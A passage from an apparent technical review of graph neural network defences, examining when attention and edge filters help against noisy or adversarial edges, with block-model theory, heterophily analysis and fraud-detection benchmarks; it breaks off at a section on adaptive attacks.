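Their remedy, InGSL, trains a second score for each edge that favours neighbours with different information. With half of the added edges removed, it raised GRCN's accuracy from 83.5% to 85.3% on Cora and from 73.3% to 76.2% on BlogCatalog, a social network, so the choice of edges affects accuracy. But both versions of GRCN use a learned graph, so this comparison does not test whether learning a graph works better than using the original graph or an MLP.

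## When node features cannot reveal which neighbours belong

Most of the filters described so far score an edge by comparing the features of its two nodes, or vectors computed from those features. Premise 2 of the argument for filtering assumes that these scores can separate harmful neighbours from the rest. That depends on how much the features reveal about the nodes' classes. Theorists have studied this using artificial graphs, where they can set the noise exactly.

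### The contextual stochastic block model

Their standard tool, the contextual stochastic block model, generates a random graph with node features. In its simplest form, each of $n$ nodes belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The features follow a normal distribution with mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability $p$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$.

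Although $\mu$ may have many entries, only a node's position along the line through the two means says anything about its class. Each node therefore comes down to a single number, which is $+\|\mu\|$ or $-\|\mu\|$ plus noise. The ratio $k = \|\mu\|/\sigma$ measures how far apart the classes lie. The best classifier that ignores the graph predicts the class from the sign of this number, and its error rate is

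$$e = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $k$.

Real graphs have more classes than the model, and features such as word counts that do not follow a normal distribution. The model's advantage is that the noise in the features, controlled by $k$, can be varied separately from the noise in the links, controlled by $p$ and $q$.

### Classes that lie far apart

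Let $a$ and $b$ be the feature values of two linked nodes. On a plot of $a$ against $b$, the four combinations of classes form the corners of a square. The two same-class combinations lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two cross-class ones. This is the XOR problem, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The original GAT cannot solve it because it applies its non-linear function to a single weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

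Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, solved it with a two-layer score:

$$s(a,b) = R\,[\phi(a+b) + \phi(-a-b) - \phi(a-b) - \phi(b-a)] = R(1-\beta)\,(|a+b| - |a-b|)$$

Here $\phi$ is LeakyReLU, $\beta$ is its slope for negative numbers and $R$ is a positive scaling factor. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the last bracket is 4 − 2 = 2. If $b$ is −1, it is 2 − 4 = −2. The score is positive when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, and its size depends on whichever is closer to zero.

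They proved that if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, this score almost certainly separates every same-class edge from every cross-class edge in a large graph. The logarithm appears because the largest of $n$ noise values grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which is about 4 for 3,000 nodes. If the graph is also dense enough, attention based on the score classifies every node correctly. This holds even if $p$ and $q$ are equal, which would make a plain average of the neighbours useless.

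But they also proved that under the same condition on $k$, the linear classifier that ignores the graph already labels every node correctly, so the filter, though perfect, cannot improve the result. With 3,000 nodes and $k = 4$, that classifier would make 0.1 errors on average.

### Classes that lie close together

For smaller values of $k$, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues proved a limit on what a score can do if it uses only the features of an edge's two nodes. It misjudges at least

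$$2\,(1-\Phi(k))^2$$

of the cross-class edges. The table compares this bound with the errors of two simple rules.

| $k$ | Nodes mislabelled by their own features | Cross-class edges misjudged, lower bound | Edges misjudged by comparing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 19% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The paper states the bound for every attention mechanism, which is too broad. A score that classifies every edge as cross-class makes no errors on cross-class edges, though it gets every same-class edge wrong. The proof covers only the score with the fewest errors overall, and it bounds that score's errors on cross-class edges only if $p \ge q$.

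The bound is also loose. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the best score checks whether $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. Its error rate is $2e(1-e)$, the same as for the earlier filter that compares predicted labels. So no score of this kind, whatever $p$ and $q$ are, can bring the average of its two error rates (cross-class edges passed and same-class edges cut) below $2e(1-e)$. At $k = 1$, a filter that passed only 10% of cross-class edges would have to cut at least 43% of same-class ones.

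The original GAT barely filters neighbours in this situation. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues proved that if $k$ and the attention parameters stay bounded as the graph grows, nearly every node gives most of its neighbours weights within a constant factor of equal weighting. They saw the same pattern in Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv after shifting the features to control the distance between one class and the rest. When the distance was small, their two-layer score did not separate the two kinds of edges, and the average weights were close to uniform.

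### The filtering dilemma

Together, these results create a dilemma for filters that rely on node features:

1. If the features reveal the classes, a filter can identify cross-class edges, but a classifier can label the nodes without the graph.
2. If the features do not reveal the classes, the graph is needed, but a filter misjudges many edges.
3. Filters therefore work best where the graph is needed least.

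An example shows how harmful the second case can be. Suppose a node has 100 neighbours, each with a two-thirds chance of sharing its label, and $k = 1$. A hard filter keeps the neighbours whose numbers have the same sign as the node's own. Their average must also have that sign, so the prediction is always the one the node's own features would give. The table shows the error rates for this example and for a noisier graph with clearer features.

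| Prediction based on | $k = 1$, 67% same-class | $k = 2$, 55% same-class |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own features | 16% | 2.3% |
| Average of all neighbours | 0.8% | 18% |
| Average after the sign filter | 16% | 2.3% |

In the first graph, the filter removes exactly the neighbours that would have corrected the node's misleading features, as CARE-GNN's filter does when a fraudster is well disguised. In the second, the filter prevents serious damage, but ignoring the graph would have worked equally well.

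Knowing which edges are cross-class would still be very useful when features are weak. For a node with ten same-class and five cross-class neighbours and $k = 0.5$, the node's own features give the wrong label 31% of the time, and the average of all 15 neighbours gives the wrong label 26% of the time. A perfect filter would reduce the error rate to 5.7%. Some errors would remain because the same-class neighbours are noisy too. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues proved that even with perfect filtering, some nodes are misclassified if $k$ is below a threshold of order $\sqrt{\log n/(n(p+q))}$, provided that $p$ and $q$ are not close to 1.

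The graph's structure can sometimes reveal which neighbours belong to the same class. If $p$ and $q$ differ enough, the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix identify the two groups of nodes exactly, and therefore every cross-class edge. But a method that has already found both groups doesn't need a filter to classify the nodes.

### Structural noise and feature noise

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of noise in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*. They define structural noise as $(p+q)/(p-q)$, assuming $p > q$, and feature noise as $\sigma/\mu$, which is $1/k$. Their simplified attention gives an edge a score of $t$ if the signs of its two nodes match and $-t$ if they differ. Setting $t = 0$ gives a plain average, and a very large $t$ gives the sign filter above.

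When the features are clear, one layer of this attention changes the class mean from $\mu$ to

$$\mu' = \frac{p e^{t} - q e^{-t}}{p e^{t} + q e^{-t}}\,\mu$$

If $p$ is twice $q$, a plain average keeps a third of the original difference between the classes, while attention with $t = 1$ keeps 87%. Attention helps most when $p$ and $q$ are close, because a plain average then removes almost all of the difference.

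When the features are very noisy, attention adds a variance of order $(e^t - e^{-t})^2\sigma^2$, which does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows. A node whose own feature has the wrong sign gives more weight to the wrong neighbours throughout its neighbourhood, so, unlike the noise in a plain average, these errors all point in the same direction and cannot cancel.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as showing that attention helps when structural noise exceeds feature noise and can hurt when feature noise is greater. Their proofs cover only the extremes. The proof that attention helps requires structural noise to grow without limit and feature noise to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof that it can hurt requires feature noise to grow without limit while structural noise stays bounded. The two measures are also on different scales (structural noise is never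 less than 1), so comparing their sizes can be misleading.

Their experiments on synthetic graphs with 3,000 nodes illustrate both the result and this problem. In the first experiment, structural noise was 5, 9 or 41, and a four-layer network became more accurate as $t$ increased. But $k$ was about 5.7, so a classifier using only the features would have mislabelled fewer than one node in 100 million. In the second experiment, structural noise was 2 and feature noise was 1, 2 or 5. A three-layer network became less accurate as $t$ increased in all three cases, including the one where structural noise exceeded feature noise.

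The dilemma is weaker between the extremes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that attention may help at moderate feature noise if $t$ is small, and the example with 100 neighbours and $k = 1$ supports this. At $t = 0.05$, neighbours with the node's own sign get about 11% more weight than the others, and the error rate falls from 0.77% to 0.55%. This slight preference helps the 84% of nodes whose own sign is right more than it harms the rest. Doubling $t$ to 0.1 raises the error rate to 0.93%. A soft filter can therefore beat both the plain average and the node's own features, but only within a narrow range of settings.

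Ma, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the node features of three real citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. GAT was more accurate than a GCN when the noise was small but became less accurate than the GCN as it increased. A network with a plain averaging layer followed by an attention layer stayed accurate throughout.

They also prove that networks of this mixed kind lower the $k$ required for perfect classification from the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$. For 3,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is a drop from about 2.8 to 0.2. In the proof, however, attention starts only after several rounds of averaging have made the features clear enough to label every node by sign, so the improvement comes from the averaging rather than the attention.

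The later experiments by Ma, Wu and colleagues fit the idea that attention helps most when links are a poor guide to labels. On five standard graphs, GAT scored between 0.6 points below and 1.4 points above a GCN. On five strongly heterophilous graphs, it scored between 0.8 and 7.7 points above. These graphs differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that structural noise is the cause.

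### Scores that use more than two nodes' features

The limit on edge errors applies only to scores computed from the features of an edge's two nodes. Edges can also have features, such as the amount and time of a payment. Fountoulakis, He and colleagues added edge features to the block model, with different means for same-class and cross-class edges. If the edge features are clear enough, attention can identify the cross-class edges even when the node features are weak. The $k$ needed for perfect classification then falls by a factor of $(p+q)/|p-q|$ compared with plain averaging. This factor is 3 if $p$ is twice $q$, and 10 if 55% of edges are same-class.

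This avoids the dilemma because the filter has a separate source of information. The model assumes that noise in edge features is independent of noise in node features. A fraudster who controls both kinds of features may be able to use them together to mislead the filter.

A score can also use wider neighbourhoods. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks*, proposed CAT, which averages each node's features with its neighbours' and then computes attention scores from the averages. They analysed a block model with three groups of nodes, whose features have means $-\mu$, 0 and $+\mu$. The task is to distinguish the middle group from the other two, which neither a linear classifier nor a one-layer GCN can do. Ordinary attention can do it if the groups lie far enough apart, but so can a non-linear rule that ignores the graph and checks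 whether a node's feature value is close to zero.

CAT changes the separation needed for perfect classification by a factor of

$$|p-q|\sqrt{\frac{n}{p+2q}}$$

With 10,000 nodes and $p = 0.5$, the requirement falls by a factor of 48 if $q$ is 0.1 and by a factor of 19 if $q$ is 0.3. But if $q$ is 0.49, the formula gives a factor of 0.8, so averaging first makes the task harder. Each node in these graphs has thousands of neighbours. For a graph of the same size with about 17 neighbours per node, 60% of them in the node's own group, the formula gives a factor of only 2.8.

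Javaloy and colleagues' synthetic tests showed both effects. When the groups were close together, one-layer GAT failed at every value of $q$, while CAT classified all nodes correctly if $q$ was small enough. When the groups were far apart, GAT classified all nodes correctly at every $q$, while CAT got worse as $q$ increased.

On all six real graphs tested, CAT had a higher average accuracy than GAT but was always within 0.4 points of a plain GCN, so averaging before scoring seems mainly to have recovered the accuracy that attention had lost. On a graph of computer products, for example, GAT reached 89.6%, while CAT and the GCN both reached 90.6%.

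### Features that identify neighbours but not the answer

In the two-class block model, one number determines both a node's label and whether its neighbours look similar. Laha, Liu and Austern (2026), in *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs*, studied a case where the label and the similarity depend on different quantities. Each node has a hidden vector $x_i$ with many entries, and the task is to predict a number that depends on one weighted sum of them. The observed features are $z_i = x_i + \text{noise}$. Genuine edges join nodes whose hidden vectors have a large dot product, and random edges are mixed in.

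A node's own features give only a noisy estimate of the weighted sum. However, comparing two nodes' features across hundreds of entries gives some indication of whether their edge is genuine. A filter can therefore help, because averaging over the genuine neighbours reduces the noise.

When features are noisy, a neighbour can pass the filter because its noise happens to match the node's own. Averaging the same features used for selection would build this noise into the result. Laha and colleagues avoid this by splitting each vector in half. They use the dot product of one half to select neighbours and average the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

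They proved that the prediction error approaches the lowest possible value as the graph grows, even if random edges outnumber genuine ones. This holds even if the noise in the features stays constant, whereas Ma, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee of perfect classification with a single attention layer requires features that become almost noise-free. Linear regression on the features alone does worse, and so does any plain averaging network of fixed depth when random edges dominate.

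The filter can help even when it is inaccurate. In one synthetic setting, with 30,000 nodes and as much noise as signal in the features, random edges outnumber genuine ones by roughly seven to one. A rough calculation suggests that the filter keeps about 55% of the genuine edges and 20% of the random ones, so most of the remaining edges are still random. These random edges do limited harm because the vectors of random neighbours tend to cancel when averaged, which would not be true of neighbours chosen by an attacker.

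The theorem keeps the weights of the plain averaging network below a fixed size, whereas the filter's averages are multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of features. This limit on the weights may account for part of the plain network's disadvantage.

Laha and colleagues also tested the filter on three real graphs, but the target values were artificial and the features came from a network first trained to predict edges, which suits this kind of filter. The filter beat both plain regression and a GCN, most clearly on nodes with many neighbours, but a fully trained attention network did better still.

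### Falling back on the node itself

Attention can also avoid damage from bad neighbours by ignoring them. In Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues' two-layer score, no neighbour's score can exceed the node's score with itself. If the scaling factor $R$ is large enough, nearly all the weight goes to the node and to neighbours on its own side of zero. The result then has the same sign as the node's own number, as with the hard sign filter. If $R$ is zero, all weights are equal and attention becomes a plain average.

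They conclude that, for every value of $p$, $q$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, graph attention can perform at least as well as the better of a linear classifier on the features and a plain graph convolution. This guarantee limits the damage a filter can do, but it does not support premise 2, because attention can meet it by following the features or averaging all neighbours, and neither requires separating good neighbours from bad ones.

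The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof sets them by hand, using the true direction of $\mu$, and someone has to choose $R$ according to whether the features or the links are more reliable. For large $R$, the proof uses a value of order $n \log^2 n/\sigma$, which is about 48,000 for 1,000 nodes and $\sigma = 1$, ignoring constants. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues also set the attention weights by hand in their experiments, including those on real graphs. A trained network has to find such weights by gradient descent from a limited number of labels. The earlier tests of GATE showed that a trained GATv2 often fails to ignore useless neighbours. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that networks learn attention poorly when features separate the classes only weakly.

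The other fallback, equal weighting, may be easier to learn. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained GATv2 on ogbn-arxiv with strong feature noise and little structural noise. Their theory predicted that attention would do worse than a GCN under these conditions, but it did about as well. They inspected the nine nodes with the most neighbours and found that GATv2 had given all neighbours nearly equal weight. Their theory assumes a fixed attention rule, so it does not cover a network that learns to stop filtering. This result may differ from the GATE tests because small attention parameters already give nearly equal weights, while ignoring many neighbours requires large ones.

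## When dissimilar neighbours are normal or useful

Even a filter that recognised every cross-class edge would help only if those edges did harm. Premise 1 is that they do, and premise 4 is that losing some good neighbours does less harm than keeping the bad ones. Both premises can be false on a graph where a node's dissimilar neighbours carry information about its class.

### Honest neighbours as evidence of fraud

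Suppose a quarter of a marketplace's users are fraudsters and every user has ten links. Fraudsters look for victims and avoid each other, so on average 90% of their neighbours are honest, compared with 70% of an honest user's neighbours. If neighbours are independent of each other given the user's label, each honest neighbour multiplies the odds that the user is a fraudster by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each fraudulent one divides them by 3. A user with ten honest neighbours therefore has an 80% probability of being a fraudster, compared with 7% for a user with seven honest and three fraudulent neighbours.

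A similarity filter can remove this evidence by cutting the mix of neighbours that distinguished a well-disguised fraudster. After filtering, he has the same kind of neighbourhood as the honest users he resembles.

Averaging preserves some of the evidence. By the formula that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues derived for two classes, the neighbours' average keeps 0.7 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.2 of the original difference between the classes, which is a fifth of it with the sign reversed. A network that stores this average separately can learn to use the reversed sign. A network that averages each node together with its ten neighbours keeps only (1 − 10 × 0.2)/11, or about −0.09, because the node's own features and its neighbours' partly cancel.

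Heterophily is useful here because the two classes have predictably different neighbourhoods. If 75% of every node's neighbours were honest, the formula would give zero and the links would carry no information about labels. At the opposite extreme, the graph in which every edge joins a blue node to an orange one has a value of −1. Yelp's value of 0.06 is close to that of random mixing.

With more than two classes, the homophily ratio can be the same for predictable heterophily and random mixing. For example, a graph might have four classes of equal size, A to D, with a quarter of each node's links staying within its class and the rest going to one partner class (A is paired with B, and C with D). The ratio is 0.25, the same as for random links, but a node whose neighbours are mostly B almost certainly belongs to A. Such patterns could explain why Chameleon's edges help a GCN even though its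 ratio is near chance.

### A perfect score on Chameleon

GNNGuard removed every edge of Chameleon, so Ngo and colleagues recorded a misclassification rate of 0.00 under all their edge attacks. The rate covers only target nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that gave every node the same label would also score 0.00.

RUNG, a defence that still used Chameleon's edges, looks worse on this measure. It misclassified up to 2.3% of targets when attacks changed one edge per target after training, and 7% to 16% when they poisoned the training graph. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless call RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs and describe GNNGuard as fragile on them.

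Any harm from removing the edges could be measured as a drop in accuracy across all test nodes of the clean graph. This requires training three models on the same splits: GNNGuard, an undefended GCN and a network that uses only the features. If GNNGuard merely matches the features-only network and the GCN beats both, the gap between the GCN and GNNGuard is the accuracy lost to filtering. Based on Ma, Shah and colleagues' accuracies of 68% for a GCN and 48% for a features-only network, that loss may be about 20 points.

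These figures also allow a rough test of premise 4. In Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests on Chameleon, the most effective attack on a GCN made it misclassify 62% of the targets by changing one edge per target. If that rate held for all nodes and attackers targeted every one, the GCN's accuracy would fall from 68% to 26%, far below that of the features-only network. But the GCN would remain more accurate than the features-only network until attackers targeted about 47% of the nodes. The numbers come from separate experiments, and the targets were not typical nodes, so the true break-even point could be quite different.

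### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of nodes

On a heterophilous graph, many genuine edges join dissimilar nodes, so low similarity is no sign of an attack. Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, compare the nodes' neighbourhoods instead. Their method, NSPGNN, adds up the features of each node's neighbours, or of nodes two steps away, and computes the cosine similarity of these sums:

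$$\cos\big((A^{\tau}X)_u,\; (A^{\tau}X)_v\big), \qquad \tau = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

One experiment attacked the Chameleon graph with two poisoning methods, Metattack and MinMax. The cosine similarity between connected nodes' own features had a similar distribution for genuine and adversarial edges. When similarity was computed from features summed over each node's neighbourhood, adversarial edges scored much lower on average than genuine ones. This difference disappeared when the sums reached five or ten steps away, because such wide neighbourhoods all look alike.

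Zhu and Ai also offer a theorem to explain why attackers link nodes with dissimilar neighbourhoods. For a simplified linear network, they derive that a training step changes the attacker's loss in proportion to

$$-\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, \delta_i \cdot \delta_j$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of two nodes' neighbourhood features and $\delta_i$ is the prediction error at node $i$, scaled by its degree. They conclude that attackers prefer pairs with a low $K_{ij}$. But this also depends on the sign of $\delta_i \cdot \delta_j$. With two classes, the errors at two nodes of the same class point in the same direction, and those at nodes of different classes point in opposite directions. A low $K_{ij}$ therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. The measured similarities are better evidence than the theorem.

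NSPGNN uses the scores to build new graphs. It links each node to the nodes with the most similar neighbourhoods and averages over those links, so every node has neighbours. It also makes each node's vector less like those of the nodes with the least similar neighbourhoods, but this second step added little in most tests.

When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, NSPGNN was 63.5% accurate on Chameleon, compared with 55.7% for the best of seven competing networks. On Squirrel, a similar graph, NSPGNN was 51.2% accurate and the runner-up 38.8%. The paper reports a relative lead of 34% on Squirrel, but that is over GARNET, which was not the runner-up. On a third graph, Crocodile, GARNET was slightly more accurate than NSPGNN when MinMax changed 25% of the edges (60.8% against 59.4%). None of these comparisons includes a network that uses only the features.

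NSPGNN assumes that nodes joined by a genuine link have similar neighbourhoods. This is false in the blue–orange graph, where all of a node's neighbours have the other colour. If the features are (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for orange, the neighbourhood similarity is 0 for every genuine edge and 1 for any two blue nodes. NSPGNN would therefore score a false link between blue nodes above every genuine link, although its new graph would still group the classes correctly.

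### A threshold for each neighbourhood

*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern by linking dissimilar nodes where neighbours are normally similar, and similar nodes where neighbours normally differ. A filter for both kinds of graph must therefore be able to remove neighbours that are too similar as well as those that are too different.

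GJDNet maps the features into three smaller spaces with trained matrices and computes cosine similarities in each. For every node, it then subtracts the median of its neighbours' similarities from their mean. A negative result indicates a few unusually dissimilar neighbours, and a positive one a few unusually similar ones. GJDNet sets a reference value $\tau$ for the neighbourhood and keeps the neighbours whose similarity is within $\varepsilon$ of it.

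Suppose a node's neighbours have similarities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.9. The mean is 0.26 and the median is 0.1, so GJDNet uses the mean as its reference. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it removes the neighbour at 0.9, which a Jaccard or cosine filter would be least likely to remove.

For the opposite case, the paper's formula also uses the mean, but a figure caption uses the median. For similarities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.6, the mean is 0.47 and the median is 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, both versions remove the outlier at −0.6, but the mean version also removes the neighbour at 0.8.

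The best settings that Cui and colleagues found make the filter very permissive. On Cora, $\varepsilon$ was 0.8, so the filter can remove a neighbour for being too similar only if $\tau$ is below 0.2. It also skips nodes with fewer than seven neighbours, which are the most exposed to false links, and the average node in their version of Cora has about four. Yet under a MinMax attack on 5% of the edges, switching the filter off lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 83.5% on Cora, and from 53.8% to 40.8% on Cornell, a heterophilous graph with 183 nodes. The 13-point drop on Cornell is hard to explain with such a permissive filter.

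When MinMax changed 25% of the edges, GJDNet led on all four heterophilous graphs tested, beating the next-best method by 6.7 points on Texas and by about one point or less on the other three. On PubMed, it scored 68.0%, against 77.1% for a method that adds links between similar nodes. As with NSPGNN, the tests did not include a features-only network, so it is unclear whether the defended graph was still worth using.

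GJDNet allows a node's genuine neighbours to differ from it, but assumes that they all differ by about the same amount. A shop linked to many customers and a few suppliers could violate this assumption, and the suppliers would then look like outliers. If an attacker adds enough false neighbours, the reference value also moves towards them.

### The case for deleting cross-class edges

In fraud detection, the rarity of fraud is a good reason to delete cross-class edges. *Addressing Heterophily in Graph Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that when fraud is rare, honest and fraudulent nodes both have mostly honest neighbours. Their neighbourhoods look alike, as in random mixing, and the cross-class links mainly dilute the fraudsters' features. This pattern fits Yelp better than the marketplace example does.

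Gao and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the cross-class edges in Yelp and in T-Finance, a graph of financial transactions, and detection improved. They apparently used the true labels to choose the edges, which weakens the evidence that these edges hurt detection, because the deletions reveal information about the test nodes. Once all cross-class edges are gone, every connected group of nodes has a single label. Detection could therefore improve even if the deleted edges had been useful.

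GHRN has to rely on predictions, so a first network estimates each node's probability of fraud. From each estimate, GHRN subtracts the average for the node and its neighbours. It scores an edge by multiplying the differences at its two ends, then deletes the edges with the lowest scores. Suppose a fraudster has an estimate of 0.3, an honest neighbour has an estimate of 0.05, and the average is 0.1 for both neighbourhoods. The differences are +0.2 and −0.05, and their product is negative, so GHRN may delete the edge. A filter that labelled nodes using a cut-off of 0.5 and then compared the labels would have treated both nodes as honest and kept the edge.

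GHRN assumes that honest nodes look less suspicious than their neighbourhoods and that fraudsters look more suspicious than theirs. But even in an all-honest neighbourhood, some nodes must look more suspicious than average, and their links can also get negative scores. The differences there are usually small, so GHRN does not remove these links first.

GHRN's performance fell when it deleted too many edges, which Gao and colleagues attribute to wrong deletions. On Yelp, it performed best when it deleted about 10% of the edges, although 23% are cross-class. Even if every deletion was correct, about 14% of the remaining edges were still cross-class. On Amazon and T-Social, it performed best when it deleted only about 1.5%. Premise 4 therefore holds for the most suspicious edges in these graphs but fails well before the filter has removed all the cross-class edges.

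Much of GHRN's performance comes from BWGNN, the network used in its best versions. On T-Social, GHRN had an AUC of 96.4%, compared with 84.1% for a method that deletes edges by node similarity and 85.0% for random deletion. But BWGNN reached 96.3% without deleting any edges.

### The case for keeping them

Several later papers argue against deleting dissimilar neighbours. *Dual-channel Heterophilic Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that excluding them can disrupt the graph's original structure. *Addressing Graph Anomaly Detection via Causal Edge Separation and Spectrum* (2025) separates same-class and cross-class edges and processes each kind with its own filters. *HSMAD* keeps cross-class edges but gives them less weight.

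*H2-FDetector* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method of this kind, uses labelled nodes to learn which edges connect different classes. It then passes similar information along same-class edges and different information along cross-class ones. A simple version would reverse the sign of messages on cross-class edges, so that an honest neighbour counts as evidence of fraud.

In the earlier example, a fraudster has five fraudulent and 95 honest neighbours. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of nodes, fraudulent neighbours send +1 and honest ones −1, and the network reverses messages between nodes with different predicted labels. If the classifier labels the fraudster correctly, the messages add up to +80 on average, whereas a hard filter would keep 4.5 fraudulent and 9.5 honest neighbours, for a sum of −5. If the classifier labels him honest, reversal gives −80. Reversal makes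 good use of cross-class links, but it amplifies the classifier's prediction for the node even when that prediction is wrong.

In GADBench, Tang and colleagues tested H2-FDetector without tuning and with most of the labels. Its AUPRC on Yelp was 59.4%, slightly above the 55.1% of an untuned BWGNN. On Amazon, it reached only 40.0%, compared with 89.1% for BWGNN. H2-FDetector distinguished the three kinds of links in these graphs, while BWGNN merged them.

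BWGNN does not classify edges at all. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, treat the features as a signal on the graph. Its low frequencies vary little between neighbours and its high frequencies vary a lot. Anomalies shift the signal's energy towards high frequencies, which plain averaging removes. BWGNN therefore combines several filters of the form

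$$W_{p,q} \propto \left(\frac{L}{2}\right)^{p}\left(I - \frac{L}{2}\right)^{q}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the normalised Laplacian, which is $I$ minus the normalised adjacency matrix. If all nodes have the same degree, multiplying by $I - L/2$ averages a node's value with the mean of its neighbours, and multiplying by $L/2$ gives half the difference between them. In the marketplace example, the averages keep 40% of the original difference between the classes and the half-differences keep 60%. The classifier receives both kinds of output, so it can use the contrast between a fraudster and his honest neighbours.

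Contrast between a node and its neighbours can reveal fraudsters if honest nodes resemble their neighbours more than fraudsters do. *Semi-supervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Robust Homophily Learning* (Ai, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that normal nodes in real graphs vary widely in their homophily. An honest user in an unusual neighbourhood may therefore differ from its neighbours as much as a fraudster does, and a fraudster with well-disguised features may show no contrast.

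BWGNN and GHRN allow the most direct comparison between keeping and deleting edges. The table gives both models' results, in per cent, on four shared graphs with all edge types merged.

| Graph | BWGNN, AUC (Gao and colleagues) | GHRN, AUC (Gao and colleagues) | BWGNN, AUPRC (GADBench) | GHRN, AUPRC (GADBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.0 | 96.1 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Yelp | 82.6 | 86.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |
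| T-Finance | 96.0 | 96.1 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| T-Social | 96.3 | 96.4 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Deleting edges helped on all four graphs in Gao and colleagues' own tests but on only one of them in GADBench. BWGNN did better than GHRN on seven of the ten GADBench graphs. The two sets of tests used different measures and settings, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but together they give no general reason to delete edges. In Gao and colleagues' results, either MixHop or GPRGNN, which also delete no edges, had a higher AUC than this version of GHRN on each of the four graphs. GHRN came out ahead on Yelp, and narrowly on Amazon, only when it treated the kinds of links separately.

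### Two graphs at once

DPF-GFD, the dual-path model that He and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps the original edges and adds a second graph. It applies BWGNN's filters to the original graph, where contrasts between neighbours may expose fraud. It builds the second graph by linking each node to those with the most similar features, then averages over these links. Fake links cannot alter the second graph, but feature camouflage can, because this path relies on nodes with similar features tending to share a label. A small neural network combines the two outputs, and XGBoost makes the final prediction.

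He and colleagues also ran XGBoost on the original features alone and on the vectors from a GCN. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Graph | PC-GNN | BWGNN | XGBoost, features only | XGBoost, GCN vectors | DPF-GFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 30.5 | 23.7 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 45.4 |
| Credit-card transactions | 34.6 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 61.7 | 76.8 |
| Elliptic | 38.7 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
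| DGraph (loans) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

DPF-GFD scores highest on every graph. On the first three, XGBoost without any links achieves at least 87% of DPF-GFD's lead over BWGNN, and the two paths add about two to three points. XGBoost also did much worse on these graphs with the GCN's vectors than with the original features, so blending a node with its neighbours discarded useful information. On the loan graph, by contrast, even plain GCN vectors beat the original features, and DPF-GFD improved on BWGNN by less than 0.1 points.

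## When the attacker knows the filter

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker chose changes as if no filter existed, so these attacks cannot test premise 3, that an attacker cannot easily make harmful neighbours score well. Testing it requires an adaptive attack, in which the attacker takes the filter into account.

### Why a known filter invites adaptation

A hard filter accepts some of a node's possible neighbours and rejects the rest. An attacker who ignores the filter wastes part of the budget on edges that it deletes, but one who knows the rule can avoid this by choosing neighbours the filter accepts. The filter then protects the node only if accepted neighbours do less harm than rejected ones or are hard to find.

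In the earlier example with seven nodes, a node and its two genuine neighbours had the value +1, and four false neighbours at −1 flipped the prediction. If a filter rejects every neighbour with a value below −0.4, the attacker can still flip the prediction with false neighbours at −0.4, but needs eight of them instead of four. The sum is then 3 − 8 × 0.4 = −0.2.

The filter helps much less if the attacker can also delete links. Once the attacker has removed both genuine neighbours, three false ones at −0.4 are enough to make the total negative, because 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. The attack then takes five changes, compared with four without the filter.

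A soft filter can be harder to evade. Suppose the node weights a neighbour with value $x$ by $(1+x)/2$. A neighbour at −1 gets zero weight, and a neighbour at 0 adds nothing to the sum. The most harmful value is −0.5, where each neighbour contributes −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, so the attacker would need 25 of them to turn the sum negative.

In this example, a neighbour's similarity and its harm depend on the same number, so the attacker can increase one only by reducing the other. But real nodes often have hundreds of features. Two papers can share much of their vocabulary and still belong to different subjects, and a link between them may get a high similarity score and still do harm. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much harm an attacker gives up by adapting to the filter.

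### Seven defences under adaptive attack

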